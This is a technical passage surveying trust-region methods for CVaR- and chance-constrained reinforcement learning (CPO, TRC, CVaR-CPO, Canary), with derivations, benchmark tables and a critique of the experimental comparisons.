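PPO's clip only discourages large changes. A trust-region method limits them explicitly, and it can then predict the effect of an update on the constraint before making it. The model for these methods is constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues developed in 2017 for limits on the mean cost. Let $\pi_k$ be the current policy, $d_k$ the discounted distribution of the states it visits and $A_C$ its cost advantage. CPO predicts the mean cost of a new policy $\pi$ as

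$$\hat\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[C] + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big].$$

The prediction does not account for the new policy visiting different states. For a small change in the policy, this error is much smaller than the change. Each update maximises the predicted reward subject to $\hat\mu(\pi) \le \ell$ and a bound $\delta$ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the action probabilities have changed. In practice, the algorithm approximates the reward and the cost by linear functions and the divergence by a quadratic function. The solution involves a multiplier, which the algorithm computes afresh for each update instead of adding up past violations.

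In the earlier one-parameter example, the reward and CVaR both equal $x$, the limit is 10, and the Lagrangian algorithm circles the solution in growing loops. A trust-region algorithm with steps of at most 0.5 cannot reach the limit from $x = 12$ in one step, so it only reduces CVaR. It reaches 10 after four updates and stays there.

That example has no noise. If an estimate of CVaR at $x = 10$ is 1 too low, the trust-region method immediately moves $x$ up by 0.5. The same error changes $\lambda$ by only 0.1 at a step size of 0.1, and later errors may cancel it. The accuracy of each estimate therefore matters more without the slow multiplier.

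### TRC: a trust region for the Gaussian formula

*TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) applies the normal-distribution formula for CVaR to the whole episode's cost, $C$. Its critics predict the mean and the expected square of the future cost from each state, and averaging these predictions over the starting states gives the mean and expected square of $C$. The resulting variance includes the differences between starting states, which are missed when CVaR is estimated separately for each state. For example, if two starting states are equally likely and one always leads to a cost of 0 and the other to a cost of 10, the variance from each state is zero, but the variance of $C$ is 25.

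TRC builds a local model of both moments, puts the predicted moments into the formula for the CVaR of a normal distribution, and requires the result to be at most $\ell$. If no policy in the trust region satisfies this, the update minimises the predicted CVaR and ignores the reward. Kim and Oh prove that the new policy's CVaR under this formula is at most the predicted value plus a term proportional to the largest change in action probabilities at any state. They drop the second term because it would force very small steps. The theorem also bounds the formula's value and not the true CVaR, so even with perfect critics the algorithm has no guaranteed limit on how much it violates the CVaR constraint.

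The dropped term can be large. Suppose an episode has two steps and no discounting. The first step always costs 3, and the second costs 2 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, depending on the action the policy takes. The expected squared total is $9(1-p) + 25p = 9 + 16p$, which rises with $p$ at a rate of 16. But the critic at the second step predicts only the expected square of the remaining cost, $4p$, so the local model rises at a rate of 4. The missing 12 is twice the product of the cost already incurred and the new cost, $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 2$.

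At $p = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the error reverses the direction of the update. The mean rises with $p$ at a rate of 2 and the true variance, $4p(1-p)$, has zero slope, so the normal formula for CVaR also rises at a rate of 2. The local model gives the variance a slope of $4 - 16 = -12$ and CVaR a slope of about $-6.4$. An update meant to reduce CVaR would therefore take the costly action more often. In CPO the corresponding correction shrinks faster than the policy change, but here part of it shrinks only at the same rate as the policy change.

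The error is small if the agent has usually incurred little cost before the current step. This was probably true in Kim and Oh's navigation tasks, where the trained robots were in a hazard area in less than 1% of steps, and TRC stayed within its limits there. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022) describes an algorithm that uses replayed data so that it needs fewer new episodes.

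### CVaR-CPO: the accumulated cost returns

*CVaR-Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Leng and colleagues, 2024) introduces CVaR-CPO, which extends the state and then applies a trust region. With $\eta$ fixed, the CVaR constraint limits the mean excess over $\eta$, which a critic can predict from the extended state. CPO's local model therefore applies to this excess as it does to any other expected cost. The method does not need to assume that costs are normally distributed, and its model includes the effect of past costs.

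Zhang and colleagues start from a bound on the difference in CVaR-related performance between two policies, then use a Lagrangian for the constrained problem to derive the optimal update. They estimate the CVaR-related value function from the quantiles of the cost distribution. The critic can therefore learn from ordinary episodes, but its tail quantiles still depend on rare outcomes.

### Canary: two moments and no assumption about shape

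Tangri and Calliess avoid tail estimates altogether. Their algorithm, Canary, aims at the chance constraint $\mathbb{P}(C>\ell)\le\varepsilon$ and enforces it through Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large cost using only its mean and variance. For any $t > 0$ and $u \ge 0$, a cost of at least $\mu + t$ makes $(C-\mu+u)^2$ at least $(t+u)^2$. The expected value of that square is $\sigma^2+u^2$, so

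$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge \mu+t) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2+u^2}{(t+u)^2}.$$

The right side is lowest at $u = \sigma^2/t$, where it equals $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+t^2)$. Setting $t = \ell-\mu$ and requiring the bound to be at most $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\Big(\frac1\varepsilon-1\Big)\sigma^2 \le (\ell-\mu)^2, \qquad \mu\le\ell.$$

The second condition is needed because squaring hides the sign of $\ell-\mu$. For example, if $\ell = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and the cost has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 1, the first condition holds by a wide margin even though almost every episode costs about 30.

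Taking square roots gives $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}\le\ell$. To see why this is stricter than a CVaR limit, write $m$ for CVaR and split the outcomes into the worst $\varepsilon$ fraction, which averages $m$, and the rest, which averages $\mu - \varepsilon(m-\mu)/(1-\varepsilon)$. The variance is at least the part that comes from the difference between these two averages:

$$\sigma^2 \;\ge\; \varepsilon(m-\mu)^2 + (1-\varepsilon)\Big(\frac{\varepsilon(m-\mu)}{1-\varepsilon}\Big)^2 = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}(m-\mu)^2.$$

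Solving for $m$ gives $m \le \mu+\sigma\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$, so any policy that meets the Cantelli condition also meets the CVaR limit. The two sides are equal only if the cost takes one value in the tail and another everywhere else. Any variation within either group makes the Cantelli condition stricter than the CVaR limit.

At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the limit has to be at least seven standard deviations above the mean. If the cost were normally distributed, a policy that just meets this requirement would exceed the limit about once in a trillion episodes, although the user allowed once in fifty. The agent may give up a lot of reward for this margin. In return, every episode with a cost contributes to the estimate, as shown in the earlier comparison of relative variances.

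### How Canary predicts the second moment

Canary needs a local model of $\mathbb{E}[C^2]$ and gets it by looking backwards. Let $y_t$ be the discounted cost accumulated before step $t$. Then

$$C^2 = \sum_t \gamma^t\big(\gamma^t c_t^2 + 2y_tc_t\big).$$

For undiscounted costs of 3, 4 and 2, the three terms are 9, $16+24=40$ and $4+28=32$, which sum to 81, the square of 9. The squared total is therefore an ordinary sum of per-step costs, provided the state includes $y_t$ and $\gamma^t$. In the two-step example where TRC went wrong, the costly action now adds $4 + 2\times3\times2 = 16$, which is the correct rate.

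The squared mean $\mu^2$ in the variance does not split this way because it is the product of the average costs of two independent episodes, so Canary squares its local model of the mean. Each update then maximises the predicted reward subject to linear versions of both conditions and the trust region. A line search shortens the step until the original predictions satisfy the constraints.

If no permitted step meets both conditions, the algorithm ignores the reward. If the mean cost can't reach $\ell$ within the trust region, the algorithm lowers the mean first. Otherwise, it keeps the predicted mean below $\ell$ and reduces the violation of the Cantelli condition as much as possible.

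This recovery mode matters in practice because the average policy in the second half of training violated the Cantelli condition in all 30 runs on EcoAnt and all 30 on PointGoal. The median distances from the mean to the limit were 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations, respectively, while $\varepsilon = 0.02$ requires seven. Most of these runs still met the chance constraint, because their cost distributions were less extreme than the worst case that the inequality allows for. On a task with a more extreme distribution, policies that violate the Cantelli condition by similar margins might also violate the chance constraint.

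### What the violation bounds cover

CPO's theory bounds how far one update can overshoot the limit, and Tangri and Calliess extend it to the Cantelli condition. For the mean cost, an update that satisfies the local constraints guarantees

$$\mu(\pi_{k+1}) \le \ell + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage under the old critic. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $\alpha$ is 1,400, so even an $\alpha$ of 0.01 allows an overshoot of 14. The factor becomes infinite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Tangri and Calliess used undiscounted costs in their experiments, so the theorem gives no finite bound for those runs.

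The bound for the Cantelli condition has the same factor, plus terms that grow like $1/\varepsilon$. It applies only to updates that satisfy both local constraints. It does not cover recovery steps, which most runs on EcoAnt and PointGoal probably needed often.

Both bounds assume exact advantages and moments. Underestimating the current policy's mean cost raises the permitted overshoot by the same amount. Underestimating the average advantage by 0.01 adds another 1 to the overshoot at $\gamma = 0.99$, because the local model divides by $1-\gamma$. New measurements at the next update can correct a chance error, but if the critic underestimates cost every time, the policy can settle above the limit while each update appears to satisfy it.

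## Results on benchmark control tasks

When the discount factor is close to 1, the bounds on constraint violation are too loose to guarantee much about a trained policy. Researchers therefore have to run the policy and count how often it exceeds the limit. Most use simulated robot tasks, many of which come from earlier work on limiting the mean cost.

### What counts as a cost

Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, one of the most common test suites, in 2019. A simulated robot has to reach a goal or press a button without entering hazardous areas or hitting objects. Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 successor, also has running tasks with a speed limit. In both suites, the robot typically incurs a cost of 1 for each step on which it breaks a rule, and 0 otherwise.

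The cumulative cost is therefore a count of unsafe steps. A robot that clips the edge of a hazard for ten steps has the same cost as one that drives through the middle for just as long. The worst episodes in these tasks are those where the robot spends the longest in danger, whether or not it does serious damage. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* uses the robot's velocity instead of the count, so a large excess of speed raises the cost more than a small one. It tests this on Point, the simplest robot in the suite, to avoid other difficulties.

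A CVaR constraint is most useful when a few episodes go much worse than the rest. This can happen in the navigation tasks, where the layout changes between episodes and some layouts can trap even a risk-averse policy. The standard running and walking tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, have far fewer such episodes. The physics is deterministic, so the only randomness is in the starting position, which varies slightly, and in the policy's choice of actions. A policy can remove the second source by acting more predictably. Luo and colleagues added risk to these tasks with a region where the reward is noisy.

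Even an example written to justify a CVaR constraint may have no real tail. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that can move or stay put at each of two steps. Moving gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, staying put gives 0 for both, and the limit on total cost is 1.95. If the agent moves with probability 0.9 at each step, the mean cost is 1.8, but 81% of episodes have a cost of 2 and exceed the limit. This is a good argument against relying on the mean, but exceeding the limit is the normal outcome, and the excess is only 0.05. CVaR is also exactly 2 for every $\varepsilon$ up to 0.81, so the tail is again flat and the CVaR gradient is zero.

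### Five methods and a 2% limit

Tangri and Calliess compared five methods on three tasks, with 30 training runs per method and task. They allowed 2% of episodes to exceed the cost limit.

- **EcoAnt:** the four-legged robot earns reward for running forwards. Each step costs half the squared length of its action vector, and the limit is 150.
- **PointGoal:** the robot drives to a randomly placed target while avoiding hazards, and the limit is 100.
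- **IcyLake:** the cost of crossing the grid is the number of visits to icy tiles. The limit is 5.5, so six visits are too many.

Canary is Tangri and Calliess's method. CPPO and CVaR-CPO constrain CVaR. CPO usually constrains the mean cost, but here it directly constrains the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the limit. PPO has no constraint.

A run counts as safe if at most 2% of its episodes exceeded the limit during the second half of training. The ± values are standard errors over the 30 runs.

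| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Safe runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% ± 0.0 | 100% | 81 ± 3 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% ± 0.2 | 0% | 123 ± 5 |
| | CPPO | 4.8% ± 0.3 | 3% | 48 ± 5 |
| | CPO | 3.0% ± 0.0 | 0% | 203 ± 6 |
| | PPO | 69.4% ± 0.3 | 0% | 1321 ± 7 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% ± 0.1 | 87% | 4.0 ± 0.6 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% ± 0.1 | 87% | 6.4 ± 2.0 |
| | CPPO | 4.5% ± 1.0 | 47% | 7.3 ± 1.6 |
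| | CPO | 6.0% ± 0.2 | 0% | 12.1 ± 1.2 |
| | PPO | 51.2% ± 0.6 | 0% | 69.0 ± 0.0 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% ± 0.7 | 87% | 0.67 ± 0.06 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% ± 0.2 | 53% | 0.93 ± 0.01 |
| | CPPO | 35.4% ± 0.2 | 0% | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| | CPO | 4.1% ± 0.3 | 7% | 0.96 ± 0.00 |
| | PPO | 30.8% ± 0.2 | 0% | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

Canary was safe in 82 of its 90 runs, CVaR-CPO in 42, CPPO in 15 and CPO in 2. On IcyLake, CPPO exceeded the limit more often than PPO, which has no constraint.

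The test is a chance constraint, and the table contains no CVaR values. But any set of episodes that meets the CVaR limit also meets the chance constraint, so a run that failed the test must have exceeded the CVaR limit over the same episodes. CVaR-CPO therefore met its CVaR constraint in at most 87% of runs on PointGoal and 53% on IcyLake, and in none on EcoAnt. The true shares may be lower, because a run can pass the 2% test while its few violations are large enough to push CVaR over the limit.

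### What the safety cost in reward

On EcoAnt, Canary earned a reward of 81, compared with 203 for CPO and 1,321 for PPO. On PointGoal, every constrained method earned less than a fifth of PPO's reward, so the constrained robots stayed safe mostly by doing little of the task. The constrained methods lost less reward on IcyLake. That task is based on FrozenLake, and if it also gives a reward of 1 for each successful crossing, Canary's agent reached the goal in about 67% of episodes and CVaR-CPO's in about 93%.

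The share of safe runs exaggerates the difference between these two methods on IcyLake. CVaR-CPO exceeded the limit in 2.0% of episodes on average, the permitted rate, so small differences between runs decided which passed. Canary passed more often, but some of its failures were much worse. Canary's standard error of 0.7 points implies that at least one run had a violation rate of about 9% or more. A designer who can test several trained policies and discard the bad ones might still prefer Canary. One who cares about the average violation rate would get nearly the same safety and more reward from CVaR-CPO.

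Tangri and Calliess also varied $\varepsilon$ in a separate test of Canary on IcyLake, with a limit of 15 and 500 runs. The violation rate settled at a quarter to a half of the permitted rate. It fell from 30% to 10% in about 20,000 steps at every $\varepsilon$, so stricter settings didn't slow this part of training.

CPO might have met the limit on EcoAnt with a stricter target. Its violation rate was 3.0% with a standard error that rounds to zero, so nearly all runs missed the limit by about the same amount. If CPO overshoots this consistently, a 1% target might have produced an actual rate below 2%, perhaps with more reward than Canary, but this would need to be tested.

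*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) uses a design that could answer this question. It adjusts each method's safety threshold until all methods are about equally safe after training, then compares their rewards. With a fixed threshold, a method can look safe simply because it is more cautious than the user asked for.

Limiting the mean cost might also have worked well. PPO exceeded the cost limits in 31% to 69% of episodes, so the limits ruled out the ordinary behaviour of a reward-seeking policy, not just its rare failures. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from lowering the cost of typical episodes, which a mean constraint also does. The comparison includes no method that limits the mean cost, so it can't separate this effect from the benefit of controlling the tail.

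### Earlier results for CPPO

In 2022, Ying and colleagues tested the original CPPO on five MuJoCo robots, with ten runs per method. Their constraint applies to the reward, and its limit changes during training. They compared CPPO with PPO and the policy gradient of Chow and Ghavamzadeh, which they implemented with a deep network. The table gives the mean reward and the standard deviation over runs.

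| Robot | CPPO | PPO | Chow and Ghavamzadeh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3515 ± 247 | 3372 ± 301 | 7 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 3681 ± 1121 | 3245 ± 947 | 929 ± 563 |
| Walker2d | 3194 ± 648 | 2946 ± 944 | 597 ± 219 |
| Swimmer | 183 ± 46 | 122 ± 8 | 55 ± 19 |
| Hopper | 3145 ± 158 | 2726 ± 886 | 1039 ± 21 |

CPPO had the highest average on every robot, but with ten runs each, only its lead over PPO on Swimmer is more than two standard errors. The table's caption describes the scores as those of the best policy, while the text describes them as final averages over the ten runs. If the caption is right, the scores favour methods whose results fluctuate more.

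A constraint can't raise the highest achievable reward, so any real gain in average reward must come from easier training. Ying and colleagues suggest that penalising low-reward episodes also raises the average. That is plausible, but it is a different benefit from keeping CVaR within a limit, and we can't tell from average rewards whether the constraint held.

The last column provides little evidence about how to handle CVaR. On all five robots, Chow and Ghavamzadeh's algorithm scored about the same as an ordinary policy gradient without a constraint, which earned 13 on Ant and 897 on HalfCheetah. Ying and colleagues attribute CPPO's advantage over both to better policy optimization, meaning that PPO accounts for most of the difference.

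They also changed the mass of four of the robots after training and, in a separate test, added noise to the robots' observations. CPPO's advantages were still largest on Swimmer and Hopper. These tests fit the paper's aim of robustness to a changed environment, but they measure average reward under each change, not reward in the worst 2% or 5% of episodes.

### Earlier results for WCSAC

Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC on Safety Gym and reported that it controlled risk better than methods that limit the expected cost. WCSAC's limit applies at every time step rather than to whole episodes.

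Two toy tasks give a clearer test of WCSAC's normal-distribution formula. In both, a spy carries out missions and leaves traces, which are the cost. In the first task, every spy completes 100 missions, so the total cost is close to normal. With a limit of 25 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the Gaussian version of WCSAC and the later version with a quantile critic both met the CVaR limit. In the second task, spies who gather too little information in their first five missions have to retire, which gives the cost distribution two peaks. With a limit of 15, only the quantile version met the CVaR limit. Each final policy ran for 10,000 episodes, so the tail contained 1,000 episodes.

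Other papers use WCSAC as a baseline, but with settings that make its scores hard to compare. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) ran it on Safety Gym at $\varepsilon = 0.9$ because this gave WCSAC its best reward and cost. At this setting, the tail contains 90% of outcomes. Under the formula for a normal distribution, the CVaR estimate is only 0.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.4 at $\varepsilon = 0.02$. In this comparison of nearly risk-neutral methods, the paper's method, Safe SAC, had similar costs and higher rewards in most of the tests.

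*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports that WCSAC can fail to find a policy that satisfies its constraint in complex environments, and suggests that the non-linear formula for risk may be the cause. The paper's experiments on Safety-Gymnasium and CityLearn, an energy-management simulator, therefore use a linear approximation of that formula. This is a reasonable way to get a stronger baseline, but the scores reported for WCSAC are from a modified algorithm.

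### How many episodes a 2% rate needs

If a policy exceeds the limit with probability $p$, the share of violations in $n$ independent episodes has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p = 0.02$ and a standard error of half a percentage point, this gives

$$n = \frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{0.005^2} = 784.$$

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* uses only 100 episodes. For a policy with a true violation rate of 2%, that gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points and a 13% chance of observing no violations.

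Estimating CVaR takes more data, because it depends on the size of violations as well as their frequency. For the exponential cost used in earlier examples, estimating CVaR at $\varepsilon = 0.02$ with a standard error of 5% of its value takes about 1,640 episodes, even if VaR is known. A cost with a heavier tail would require more episodes.

Tangri and Calliess count violations over the second half of training rather than over a fixed number of test episodes, so the number of episodes depends on how long each one lasts. The episode counts in the next table are based on the original tasks' limits of 1,000 steps for Ant and PointGoal and 100 for FrozenLake. The counts would be higher if some episodes ended early.

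| | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per run | 10 million | 2 million | 1 million |
| Steps per update | 2,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Full-length episodes per update | 2 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Full-length episodes in the second half | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

On these assumptions, each run has more than the required 784 episodes, with the smallest margin on PointGoal. A PointGoal run with a true rate of 1.5%, CVaR-CPO's average, would fail the 2% test by chance about 8% of the time. Having only 30 runs adds further uncertainty. If a method is safe in 26 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of safe runs is about 70% to 95%.

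The small number of episodes per update is a bigger concern. On EcoAnt, with two episodes per update and a violation rate of 2%, a violation occurs about once every 25 updates. CPPO sets its penalty $\lambda$ from these rare events, so $\lambda$ tends to fall for many updates and then jump. Larger batches might have helped both CVaR methods, but the comparison doesn't test this.

Such small batches may have affected Canary too. Its plug-in variance, computed from two episodes, is on average half the true variance. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a policy then appears to satisfy Canary's condition when the limit is about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, although the exact condition requires seven. This could explain why the runs on EcoAnt and PointGoal settled at medians of 6.1 and 5.0. If so, larger batches would make Canary more cautious and lower its reward further.

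### Costs during training and after it

The average violation rate during training can differ from the final policy's violation rate. If the rate falls steadily from 3% to 1% over the second half of training in one run and rises steadily from 1% to 3% in another, both runs average 2%, but the first ends with a much safer policy. Tangri and Calliess reduce this difference by lowering the learning rate to zero, so the policy changes little near the end. They also measure how much each run's violation rate varies over the second half. Canary's rate varied least on all three tasks, although on IcyLake its standard deviation was only slightly lower than CVaR-CPO's (0.71 versus 0.75 points).

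Costs during training also include the effects of exploration. On EcoAnt, exploration alone can push the cost above the limit of 150. The ant has eight motors, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each adds an average of $0.5 \times 8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.16$ to the cost per step, or 160 over 1,000 steps, even if the ant's average action is to do nothing. Switching off this noise after training would give a lower cost than the one in the table. The comparison therefore partly measures how quickly each method stops exploring.

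*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* reports the number of violations during training and the violation rate in testing. The training count matters for a robot that learns in the real world, where violations do damage, but not for a policy that trains in simulation, where only the final behaviour matters.

Final cost and total violations during training can rank methods differently. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) reports both for ten methods that limit the mean cost, using eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five runs each. Methods with Lagrangian-style updates earned high rewards but accumulated many violations. The same may well hold for CPPO, whose multiplier rises only after violations occur.

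### Limits and tuning

Within each task, Tangri and Calliess gave every method the same cost limit, 2% target and number of steps. But they chose limits that some policy can meet under Canary's own, stricter condition. This excludes tasks where some policies satisfy a CVaR or chance constraint but none satisfies Canary's condition. Such tasks would be a useful test of whether the CVaR methods have an advantage when Canary has no valid solution.

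Tangri and Calliess searched for the best settings only for CPPO, trying 12 combinations on each task, with two runs per combination on EcoAnt and PointGoal and five on IcyLake. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, they then tried higher values of the gain, which controls how strongly the penalty reacts to the current violation. On EcoAnt, raising the gain to 600 lowered the violation rate to about twice the permitted 2%, but at gains of 1,200 and above, training became unstable and the reward collapsed. A better gain alone therefore seems unlikely to have fixed CPPO's performance on EcoAnt, though larger batches might have.

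Tangri and Calliess point out that this search favours CPPO over their own method. It also favours CPPO over CVaR-CPO, Canary's closest competitor on safety, which ran with default settings. CVaR-CPO's distributional critic had only 64 units per layer, while the networks shared by all methods had 256. Zhang and colleagues developed CVaR-CPO for problems where the agent must stay under the limit with high probability, so its failure in all 30 EcoAnt runs is a poor result. A larger critic or a stricter CVaR limit might have improved it.

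WCSAC is missing from the comparison because it learns from stored data, while the other methods use only fresh episodes. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the need for fresh data as a weakness of TRC and CVaR-CPO, and adapts CVaR-CPO's quantile critic for an algorithm that can reuse old episodes. A fair comparison of the two kinds of method would have to report results at several amounts of data, because a method that reuses data may perform better than the others after 100,000 steps but worse after 10 million.
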